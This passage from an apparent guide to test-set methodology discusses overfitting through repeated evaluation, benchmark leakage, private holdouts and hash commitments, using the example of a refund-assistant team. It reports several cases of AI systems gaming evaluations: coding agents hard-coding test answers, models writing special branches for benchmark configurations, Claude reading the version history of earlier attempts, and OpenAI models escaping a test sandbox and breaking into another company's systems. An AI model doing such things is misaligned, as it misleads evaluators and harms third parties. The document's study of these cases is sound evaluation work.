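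The contest results are good evidence about large test sets. Among the 32 accuracy contests with listed sizes, the median public test set had 3,000 cases, and only two had fewer than 100. Contestants also had separate training data. They could see the test inputs but not the answers, and the leaderboard showed them only a total score.

### Research agents that see only feedback

An AI agent can try hundreds of versions of a model without getting tired, so it might overfit where people had not. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this on eight datasets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026). The tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images, modelling text, generating images and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. For up to several hundred rounds, a Claude Opus agent edited a training script, trained a model and received its score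 on a validation set. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases, except in the language task, which used 5 million tokens. The researchers also kept a separate set that no agent could access. On all eight datasets, scores on the validation set and this separate set stayed close throughout.

They think this happens because successful strategies have short descriptions. A developer may look at hundreds of scores but usually keeps only a handful of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. A description that short can contain little information about the quirks of particular test cases.

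Because an agent can start afresh with no memory, Bertran and colleagues could test the idea directly:

1. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read its records and summarised the strategy in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32.
2. A third agent, the reproducer, received the summary, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation set or to the explorer's own code.
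3. The researchers compared the reproducer's model with the explorer's on the validation set, and counted a success if it was no more than 5% worse in relative terms.

The reproducers succeeded at 38 of the 41 checkpoints with either 32 or 64 tokens. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In one language-modelling run, the explorer made about 30 non-default choices, and its result could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one. In tests on six of the datasets, reproducers given a blank summary only roughly matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries conveyed something the agents would not have tried anyway.

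Bertran and colleagues also restricted the explorer's feedback to one bit per submission, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. Over three runs per dataset, these explorers did as well as or slightly better on the unseen cases than those that received full scores, so the exact scores apparently had not helped much.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far a score can be from the truth. The argument is the same kind of counting as in REUSE. Suppose the explorer may make T submissions. The first always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement the other j − 1 have fallen somewhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions. The number of ways this can happen is

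N(j) = C(T − 1, j − 1)

Each of these histories leads to one particular model. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every such model, and dividing the permitted error among them, gives a margin for the j-th improvement:

ε(j) = √( ln(2N(j)/δ(j)) / 2n )

Here n is the number of validation cases and δ(j) is the share of the total error δ allotted to that improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, every improvement's score is within its margin of the true value. The limits on submissions and improvements must be set in advance.

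The researchers allowed 50 submissions, seven improvements and a total error of 5%, divided equally. With 5,000 cases, the margin is about 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. By then there are about 14 million possible histories, but the margin has only doubled because it depends on the logarithm of that number. A tighter version of the calculation for right-or-wrong answers gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The observed gaps between the validation and unseen sets were at most 1.9 points.

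There is a similar bound for the written summaries. If a summary has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the margin is

√( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

This bound is too loose to be very useful. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 cases, it is about 20 percentage points. It also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's original. The case for the short-description explanation therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Both bounds also assume that the validation cases did not contaminate the agent's training data, which is hard to verify for public datasets.

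### When the developer can see the cases

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the same agents overfit by telling the explorers to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the result on unseen cases.

Besides receiving the new instruction, the agents could now open the validation set and read its examples and labels. On five of the eight tasks the set was smaller than before, with 200 cases instead of 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and on two the researchers had added wrong labels. In every task, agents trained on the validation cases. The figure of 38 in 102 therefore reflects the instruction combined with access to the labels, and doesn't show what the same instruction would have done to an agent that received only scores.

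Agents given 128-token descriptions failed to match the original results at all 38 checkpoints where those results were inflated, and at 6 of the other 64. These agents didn't have the validation data, so they couldn't train on it even if a description included that instruction.

In July 2026, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues reported a case of unintended bias from repeated use in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They run a service that checks memorised recitation of the Quran, and needed software to identify the verses in a rough speech transcript and match its words to them. They gave the job to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three runs each. An agent could change its program, measure the result and keep the change if the score improved, for up to 30 experiments or one hour. The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better: one for finding the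 right verses, one for assigning words to verses, and one for rejecting recordings that contained no recitation. An empty program scored 2.0.

In the first study, the agents improved the program on the same 258 recordings that determined its score, and the failure report printed the expected answers. Codex did better, averaging 0.007 to Claude Code's 0.078, but part of its lead came from memorisation. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program also had a lookup from a particular garbled transcript to its answer.

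For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the agents 151 recordings to work on and kept 107 back. They told both agents about the split, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. They also fixed three hypotheses in advance: Codex would have a much larger gap between optimised and held-out scores, its lead would narrow or reverse on the held-out recordings, and both agents would stay far ahead of the empty program.

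| Run | Error on the 151 optimised recordings | Error on the 107 held-out recordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

The mean gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, which nominally confirmed the first hypothesis. But the held-out set had only two recordings without recitation, and Codex's second program wrongly accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. Without that mistake, Codex's mean gap would have been about 0.064, not much more than Claude Code's. On the other two parts of the score, Codex's programs had a lower average error on the held-out recordings than Claude Code's (0.085 against 0.121). The third hypothesis also held.

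The memorised verse numbers had disappeared, but Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things at once, so they can't tell which change removed them. The optimised scores were still far too optimistic. Two of the Codex programs made about ten times as many errors on the held-out recordings as on the ones they had been tuned on. If the single missed rejection is excluded, though, the programs with the lowest optimised errors were mostly also among the best on the held-out recordings. As with the image classifiers, the optimised scores were more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating their performance.

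### Programs that recognise the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) describes overfitting without access to any hidden answers. The task was to speed up programs that run on a graphics processor. In each round, a language model rewrote the program, the test harness ran it on a few configurations (typically three combinations of problem size and other settings), and the search kept the new version if it scored higher. The model received detailed results for each configuration. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a configuration that the search had never measured.

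Three models worked on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In 53 of the 65 completed searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53, or 30%, the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Ten of these programs were slower there than the original, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong answers.

| Task | Model | Speed on measured configurations (original = 1) | Speed on held-out configuration | Explanation |
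|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck round | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | separate fast path for the measured setting |
| Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | separate fast path for the measured sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | rewritten routine that is slow in heavier use |
| Lookup proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong answer | faulty constant in code the search never ran |
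| Bucket sorting of curve points | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | method suited only to evenly spread data |
| Number-theoretic transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | hardware already at its limit |

Nobody had asked the models to game the test. In the sumcheck task, every measured configuration had a parameter d equal to 2. The model added a fast branch for that value, which it described in its response as "the benchmark case", and left all other values to slower general code. The held-out configuration had d equal to 3, so it ran the slower code. Gallego calls such a branch a fingerprint, because the program identifies the test and behaves differently on it.

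The instructions for three tasks accidentally named the held-out configuration. Several models wrote a special branch for it and so passed the final check. When Gallego repeated these searches with the names removed, all the branches that had depended on the disclosure disappeared. In one case, the speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original. The 30% failure rate therefore leaves out some fingerprinting that the check missed.

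The 30% also reflects more than overfitting from reuse. Gallego chose held-out configurations that differed in kind from the measured ones, so the gap includes what Recht and colleagues would call a distribution gap. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware could not run any faster. Gallego also ran only one search per combination of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of these searches, one result recurred almost exactly, one recurred through a different fingerprint, and the third did not reproduce the original gain.

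### Information compared with the number of cases

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. In the bounds for limited feedback, possible inflation grows with the square root of the information that reaches the developer, divided by the number of cases. Gallego derives a bound of this kind for the search loop. If k is the number of bits of feedback, N the number of test configurations and β the permitted risk, then with probability at least 1 − β no measured score exceeds the true one by more than

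√( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

as a fraction of the full range of scores. Ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback on three configurations, with a 5% risk, give a margin of 1.33. That is larger than the whole range, so the measured score guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. With the detailed reports that the models actually received, which Gallego counts as 1,920 bits, it would take about 67,000.

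A short description therefore protects only if there are many cases. The instruction to treat d = 2 separately is very short, but it singled out every configuration that the search measured. A 32-token summary can't pick out more than a few of 5,000 varied cases. Codex's lists of verse numbers fall in between, since each entry fixes a recording or two and a useful list soon gets long.

Repeated use biases scores more on a small holdout set than on a large one, even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose the refund team tries 12 equally good versions of its assistant, and each version has an independent 50% chance of passing each of the 30 holdout cases where results vary. The best of the 12 will then score about 7 points above their common average. The public sets in the Kaggle accuracy contests had a median size of 3,000 cases. With that many cases of the same makeup, the gap would be only about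 1 point.

The effort a developer puts into raising the score also affects the bias, but less predictably. In the first recitation study, Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when its error was between 0.062 and 0.088. Codex was only modestly ahead by then, at 0.026 to 0.044, and gained the rest of its lead in later experiments, when it was writing special cases for the remaining failures. In the second study, which prevented memorisation, two Codex runs again went on for 20 experiments or more. Much of their late progress did not carry over to the held-out recordings, but it did not make results there worse. Hundreds of rounds against a large validation set did little damage in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, while 10 to 15 rounds were enough to do damage in Gallego's. Extra effort seems to do most damage when the easiest remaining way to raise the score is to deal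 with individual cases.

### A team tuning prompts on a few dozen cases

None of these studies examined a team adjusting a prompt against 60 cases, so the refund team has to judge which study its situation resembles.

The team's 60-case test set has least in common with those in the research on ImageNet and Kaggle, where the reassuring results come from thousands of cases. If the team saw only a yes or no for each version, Bertran and colleagues' formula, under the same limits they used, would give margins of about 22 points at the first improvement and 43 at the seventh. These margins are worst-case guarantees. The actual bias would probably be much smaller, but with 60 cases the team can't use the guarantees to show that.

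If the developers read failed holdout cases, their situation is closer to that in the first recitation study. An instruction in the prompt such as "if part of the payment was by gift card and the parcel arrived late, offer store credit" may be sensible policy, or it may be there because of a single test case. A team can add many such instructions to a thousand-word prompt without noticing that it is memorising the test.

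Gallego works through an example with 48 cases, close to the team's situation. A developer who asks six yes-or-no questions about which version scores higher can raise the measured score by at least 3 points on average, and by about 14 in simulation, without improving the system. The example assumes the developer can divide the cases into 12 equally common types and raise or lower performance on each by half the full range. A prompt with separate rules for different kinds of request gives a developer some of that control, but few real changes have such large effects.

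The team could borrow the reproduction test from Bertran and colleagues. Someone would describe in two sentences how version B differs from version A, and a colleague who had never seen the holdout would write a new prompt from A, that description and the development cases. If the new prompt did about as well as B, B's advantage would probably be general. If it did only about as well as A, the team would have reason to suspect that B's prompt contains rules fitted to particular cases. With only 60 cases, though, the standard error of a difference like the one between A and B is almost 6 points, so the test would detect heavy memorisation but not a few points of bias. The test would also use the holdout once more.

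## Keeping test cases unseen by developers and models

The refund team's 60 holdout cases can become known by accident. A developer may open the wrong report, the company that hosts the model may store the prompts, or the assistant may come across the answers during the test. The team can't undo any of this and can only replace the cases.

### How cases become known

Publication is the best-known way for test cases to get into training data. Once they are on the web, the programs that collect training text will probably copy them. Küpers expects this to happen to the Namibian translation benchmark, including the 180 items that teams promise not to look at. Developers can search their training data for matching text, but this misses reworded cases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly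 small model to the level of GPT-4.

Testing a commercial model means sending the cases to its provider. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, describe a private test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, which they have run on 53 models. Where a provider offers terms that rule out training on the prompts or storing them, they use those terms, but some providers don't offer them. They also reuse the same items, so the exposure accumulates. The models receive the grammar sentences without the labels that say which ones contain an error, so a provider that trained on the sentences would not learn the answers directly. The translation half is less protected, because judge models from three providers receive the intended meaning of each sentence.

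The refund team has the same problem if its assistant runs on a hosted model. Each run of the holdout sends all 60 requests to the provider. If a hosted model also grades the replies, the provider receives the criteria too.

Reports of test results can also reveal answers. A tool that prints the expected answer beside each failure is useful on the development set, but on the holdout it reveals the answers to every person or coding agent that reads the report. In the first recitation study, Codex had such a report and wrote verse numbers into its programs. A holdout report is safer if it contains only the total score or a yes-or-no decision.

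An agent that can open files may find answers in the test environment itself. Angulo and colleagues give as examples version histories that contain the correct fix for a programming task, solutions in configuration files, and leftovers from earlier runs. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history of previous attempts, and recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that agents with web access can find benchmark answers in public copies of a dataset during the test. This can happen even if the model finished training before the test existed.

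Angulo and colleagues recommend cutting off network access and reading the record of each run for signs that the system found an answer instead of working it out. They do not count an instruction to leave the answers alone as a safeguard, because the test would then depend on the system obeying it. Network isolation and review of the records can both fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and the independent investigation found altered transcripts. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test, so the incident is poor evidence of how often such failures happen.

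Keeping developers away from the test cases is hard because reading failures is part of their job. Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts to check whether the model made a mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. But if the people who read holdout failures also write the fixes, the cases influence the system, as they did in the Agaram project. The refund team could separate the two jobs by having someone who does not work on the assistant read the holdout failures and report only mistakes in the cases or the grading.

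Even a set that stays secret can be easier than it looks. Angulo and colleagues argue that holding cases back prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, the kind in which the cases themselves reach the training data. Finding answers during the run is another. The remaining three can occur although no case has leaked:

- The model has trained on the documents from which somebody wrote the cases.
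- The test asks the model to predict an event, and the training data already contains the outcome.
- The model has seen so many problems of the same pattern that it can answer without the reasoning that the test should measure.

If the refund team wrote its holdout cases from old support conversations and then fine-tunes the assistant on the same conversations, restricting access to the cases will not help much.

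Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none addressed all five kinds. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the study's more detailed counts are uncertain.

### Evidence of leakage

Evaluators can look for leakage by writing a new test that closely resembles the public one. GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, was a standard test of language models for years. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI created GSM1k, a private set of about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty. They had people write the problems without help from language models.

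The current version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports accuracy up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while many leading models showed little or no drop. The first version put the largest drop at 13 points, and later writers still quote that figure.

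A drop in accuracy alone does not prove leakage, because the new problems might be harder, as seems to have happened with the new ImageNet pictures. The better evidence in GSM1k is that some models lost accuracy while others of similar ability did not. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) offers more direct evidence. It covers 20 benchmarks and four public base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Given a few solved examples and a test question, a base model will usually answer the question and then write more questions in the same format. The researchers let each model continue up to a length limit and compared its output with the rest of the test set.

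A case counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, none of which could be in the prompt. Differences in capitals and spacing did not matter, but paraphrases did not count. After solving one programming problem from HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, and it repeated the original's misspelling of "example".

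| Share of cases reproduced in full | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
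| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average score over all 20 benchmarks** | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| **Average with leaked cases marked wrong** | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the leaked cases are marked wrong. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On GSM8K it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the problems could still earn credit. ERNIE therefore solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced, compared with about 92% of those it had. Excluding the leaked problems would lower its score by about 5 points instead of 74. This may be too lenient, because the model could have trained on problems it did not happen to write out. The true effect is probably between 5 and 74 points.

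All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but the researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage, because the test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and a model given one can write the other. They also warn that finding no matches does not show that the training data was free of test cases.

The same study looked for leakage in finished agents. On 9 of 63 tasks in the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included possible hidden grading rules that were absent from its instructions. The output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task. In a task about harmonising a melody, K3.1 Pro's output listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. This is weaker evidence than the copied questions because an automatic judge identified the rules, each model made only one attempt per task, and vocal ranges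 are a textbook convention that a model might produce without having seen the test.

Leakage is especially hard to detect when a case has appeared in the training data only once or twice. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews methods that try to tell from a model's behaviour or internal activity whether it was trained on a given item. Given one item from the training data and one new item, one published method picked out the training item 54% of the time if that item had appeared once and 52% if it had appeared twice, where guessing would give 50%. A team that wants to trust its holdout therefore has to control access from the start.

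### Who can see what

Test owners have tried several arrangements, which differ mainly in what reaches the companies whose models they test.

| Test | What the public can see | What the makers of tested models can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ongiini-Eval-OW (planned) | all 600 items | all 600 items |
| ARC Prize, private contest set | scores | scores |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | scores | the tasks, as prompts |
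| M-GATE | method and unused sample items | the test sentences, as prompts; makers of the judges also receive the intended meanings |
| NitiBench+ | 498 items with answers | the 500 test questions, as prompts; makers of the judges also receive the answers |
| FrontierMath | a few sample problems | the problems, as prompts; OpenAI also has most of the solutions |

Under the strictest arrangement, developers hand over their system to whoever holds the test cases. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, in which people and AI systems work out unfamiliar rules. For its contests on Kaggle, entrants submit their programs, and Kaggle runs them offline on a private set. The entrants learn only their scores. But AI companies rarely hand over their best models, so ARC Prize tests those on a separate set through the companies' commercial interfaces. It calls that set semi-private because the tasks pass through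 the companies' servers, although the answers do not.

An owner can also keep the grading material private when the tasks are not. The maintainer of *GateTruth* (2026), a test of how well models write chip designs, runs every model and checks the designs against private test inputs. A model needs the task description to produce a design, but not those inputs.

Pairing a private test set with a similar public one can help detect when a model has trained on the public questions. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) built 1,670 questions about Thai law from court decisions. They keep 500 private as a test set and have published 498 others, selected the same way, with the courts' answers. For 13 models they ran on their own machines, scores on the two sets differed by 0.05 points out of 10 on average and never by more than 0.16. If a new model does much better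 on the public set than on the private one, it has probably trained on the public set.

Dividing one pool of items also avoids the main weakness of GSM1k, which had to match the difficulty of problems written years earlier by other people. *Excess Separability* recommends that every new benchmark set aside a random share of its items for this purpose. Four widely used tests, including MMLU, have no matching held-out set.

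The remaining 672 NitiBench+ questions are a reserve that will replace the test set if it leaks. All three parts have had some exposure to models. Claude models screened the court decisions and drafted the questions. Three commercial models graded answers to the whole collection, including the reserve, by comparing them with the court's verdicts. The companies behind these models may not have trained on this material, but it has passed through their systems. A model's training data may also include the original court decisions. That would help it on both twins, so the gap between them would stay small.

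FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, created with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI also tests OpenAI's models, and it did not disclose the funding until December 2024. In January 2025 it explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions. For a holdout of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

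Epoch AI can use the 50 problems to check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems whose solutions the company has. But with so few problems, it can detect only a large advantage. If a model solves about half the problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 has a standard error of almost 8 points, so a gap of up to about 15 points could be chance. The check also can't detect any benefit from having seen the statements, since OpenAI has those for both groups. Other companies have neither the statements in advance nor the solutions, which makes comparisons between their models and OpenAI's harder to interpret.

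A small team can do much to keep test cases unseen by working in the right order. For their main comparison, Kumaresan and colleagues used 100 prompts that a native speaker wrote after the team had fixed the training data. They also settled on their final model before it answered any of the prompts, so neither the data nor the choice of model could have been tuned to them. A model judge preferred the final model's replies to those of the earlier public version by a net 30 points (95% interval 14.5 to 45). The team disclosed that it later used the same prompts for exploratory work.

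The refund team could do the same and have a colleague from customer service write a few dozen new cases once the final version is ready. This would not help with later versions, because the developers would build them after seeing the results.

### Showing that the cases have not changed

Outsiders who can't see a private test can't tell whether its owner changed the cases after the results came in. A hash commitment lets them check this later. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. A common choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

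The refund team would proceed as follows:

1. It serialises the test, which means writing all 60 cases to a single file in a fixed order and format. The file should include the criteria, the grader's instructions and the pass marks.
2. It generates a long random value and puts it at the front of the file.
3. It computes the hash of the result. If S is the serialised test and r the random value, the commitment is h = SHA-256(r ‖ S), where ‖ means that one follows the other.
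4. It publishes h, before the test, in a place where it can't change the text or the date.
5. It runs the test and reports the score.
6. It reveals r and S. Anybody can now compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The random value r stops outsiders from guessing the cases. Suppose an outsider knew the whole file except for one refund amount between 1 and 1,000 euros. Without r, they could hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched. With 256 random bits in front, they would have to guess those as well, which is not feasible.

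If the hashes match, the revealed file is the one the team had when it published h, so the team can't have dropped an awkward case or relaxed a criterion since then. A developer could still have read all 60 cases and tuned the assistant to them, before or after the team published the hash. The match also doesn't show that the cases were good or that the reported score came from them. A dishonest team could publish several commitments and later reveal only the most flattering test, so teams should say in advance which hash belongs to which test.

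Revealing the file ends its use as a holdout. To avoid this, the team can hash each case separately, with its own random value, and publish all 60 hashes. If somebody disputes the result on one case, the team can reveal that case and keep the other 59 secret.

### The cost of secrecy

People who can read a test can find its mistakes, as the auditors of Terminal-Bench did. When a test is private, only its owner and the people the owner lets see it can find them. Private tests also have mistakes, such as those Epoch AI corrected in the second version of FrontierMath.

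Outsiders also have to take the grading on trust. With the right software, they can reproduce *GateTruth*'s measurements of a chip design's timing and power use, but not its assessment of whether the design works correctly. Burkert and colleagues accept that other researchers can't rerun their items to check a particular score.

Owners can offer some evidence without releasing the test. Burkert and colleagues publish their prompts, procedures and sample items they wrote but never used in the live test. They also had three professional linguists score 300 translations without knowing the model judges' scores. The average human and judge scores had a correlation of 0.78, slightly higher than the typical correlation between two of the linguists. This is good evidence for the grading in general, but it can't reveal a mistake in a particular grammar sentence. The samples can't either, because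 they don't count towards a score.

Publishing a matching set of questions alongside the hidden one lets outsiders check more of the benchmark. Akarajaradwong and colleagues released 498 public questions with the grading rubric, the judges' instructions and the rules for matching legal citations. If their method of turning court decisions into questions regularly produces a certain kind of error, readers should be able to find examples in the public set, though they would still miss errors that occur only in the 500 hidden questions.

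Another reply is to give the test to an independent custodian that keeps the cases, runs the models and investigates complaints. NIST's new testing programme gives a government body a similar role. The custodian should not depend on the companies it tests, which is why OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath drew criticism. A custodian can also admit outside auditors who agree not to share the cases, much as *Excess Separability* suggests for reserved items. Each auditor increases the risk of a leak, however, so the owner has to weigh that risk against the errors auditors may find.

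Owners can also publish the cases once they no longer need them for testing. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k after models had nearly mastered it or a set date had passed. Delayed release lets anyone check the cases, the grading and any hash commitment, but corrections may come after people have acted on the scores. The refund team can do the same inside the company by opening a retired holdout to the developers, who can look for grading mistakes and then add the cases to the development set.

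## Freezing a test set, and replacing it when it must change

Keeping a test secret does not make its scores comparable. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini (high) had three different scores on FrontierMath. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives 20% with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool. A commenter from Epoch AI on the post gives 11% for Epoch AI's own run. The commenter did not know how OpenAI had reached its higher scores, but suggested it might have used extra computing power, tools or a vote among several answers.

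### What has to stay the same

To compare two systems, a team has to hold constant everything else that affects the score. Each change in this table could raise or lower the refund assistant's score even if the assistant stayed the same.

| What to fix | Example of a change | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | customers' messages now include the order number | up |
| Reference answers | the expected refund now includes postage | down for versions that leave postage out |
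| Split | five easy development cases move into the holdout | up |
| Grader code | the grader accepts "€20" as well as "20.00" | up for versions that write amounts that way |
| Judge model and its prompt | a stricter model replaces the old judge | down |
| Tools in the test environment | the mock payment system explains why a refund failed | up |
| Time and token limits | the limit per request falls from ten minutes to two | down, mostly for slow versions |
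| Number of attempts | the best of three attempts counts instead of the only one | up |
| Rule for crashed runs | the team leaves them out instead of counting them as failures | up |

Some settings can change a score without causing an error message. El Filali and Bedar list the template that marks who is speaking, the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and the type of chip. Some servers also cut off the end of a long prompt without warning, so the model fails a question it never received. A provider can also update a hosted judge model, so the team should record the exact version.

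The number of attempts can affect a score more than any real improvement does. If the assistant handles a certain request correctly 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 98%, and the chance that all three do is 42%. Anthropic recommends measuring whether every attempt succeeds for products that customers expect to work every time. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 29% in a single run, so the two figures don't show which model is better. Access to a tool may also make a large difference. In the same analysis, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system solved, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that it was the only one with web search.

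Epoch AI's current rules for FrontierMath show how much detail a frozen setup needs. A model may use one million tokens per problem, counting input and output. Once it reaches 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. A model that submits nothing gets zero. Each piece of code may run for 30 seconds, with fixed versions of eight Python libraries.

That last rule covers a model that runs out of tokens, but a run can also end because the test server breaks down. Suppose version B passes 45 of its 60 runs and three of the others crash. B's score is 75% if the team counts the crashes as failures, 79% (45 out of 57) if it leaves them out, and 80% if it repeats them and B passes all three. A sensible rule is to count a crash as a failure if the assistant caused it and to repeat the run if the test environment did. The team should adopt the rule before it sees any scores.

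The software that runs a test can also affect the results. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by their "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. When METR moved its tests from its own software to a widely used framework, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, and both models' success rates were significantly lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but the difference in its success rate was within the noise.

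METR's reference values are the times people need for each task, so the method of timing people must also stay the same. METR (2026) estimated that different conventions could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and considered consistency most important.

The refund team may give a new version of the assistant better tools, because those are part of the product, but it must keep the mock order database the same, because that is part of the test. Separating the product from the test is harder when comparing models from several companies, since each model may work best with different supporting software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose a suitable setup for each model on a small development set, then run the main test on separate tasks. This keeps the selection procedure the same for every model, even though the setups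 differ.

### Correcting the set without losing the old scores

Faults will turn up in any test set, and a few rules let a team correct them while keeping its records usable:

1. Nobody edits a case, grader or setting within a numbered version of the holdout.
2. Anyone who finds a faulty case marks it, with the date and the reason, and leaves it in place.
3. Corrections, withdrawals and additions go into a new version, with a log of every change.
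4. The team scores the same systems on the old and new versions and reports both results.

Marking a case preserves the evidence. If somebody deletes the case, nobody can reproduce the result of 45 out of 60 or check whether the deletion favoured one of the systems.

Suppose the refund team discovers four faulty cases in its holdout. In each, the customer has two open orders and does not say which one the request is about, yet the criteria accept a refund on only one of them. An assistant that picks an order at random passes half the time. All four are among the 30 cases where results vary. Version B passed three of the four, and version A passed one, which B also passed. The team marks the four cases in holdout v1 and removes them from holdout v2.

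| | Holdout v1 (60 cases) | Holdout v2 (56 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 39 passes (65.0%) | 38 passes (67.9%) |
| Version B | 45 passes (75.0%) | 42 passes (75.0%) |
| B's lead | 10.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | −1 to +21 | −4 to +18 |

B's percentage happens to stay the same and A's rises by almost three points, although neither assistant has changed. If a later version C passes 43 of the 56 cases, or 76.8%, comparing it with A's old 65% gives a gain of 11.8 points, whereas the gain on the same 56 cases is 8.9 points.

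Withdrawing cases takes little work, because the team can recalculate scores from the results it already has. If it adds cases or changes what the assistant receives, it has to run the old systems again. It should then also report the score on the cases that both versions of the test set share, to separate the effect of the withdrawals from that of the additions.

The log entry for this change could be one line: "v2: withdrew cases 14, 22, 37 and 51, request fits two orders; A 39/60 to 38/56, B 45/60 to 42/56; no other changes." Developers can safely read this entry because the four cases no longer count. An entry describing a correction to a case still in use would expose that case, so the full log should stay with the people who keep the holdout.

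### Where a newly found failure belongs

After release, a customer returns one item from a three-for-two offer, and the assistant refunds the full price. The developers read the conversation, find the gap in the instructions and fix it. That conversation belongs in the development set, where they can use it to check whether a later change breaks the fix. It can't go into the holdout, because the developers used it to write the fix.

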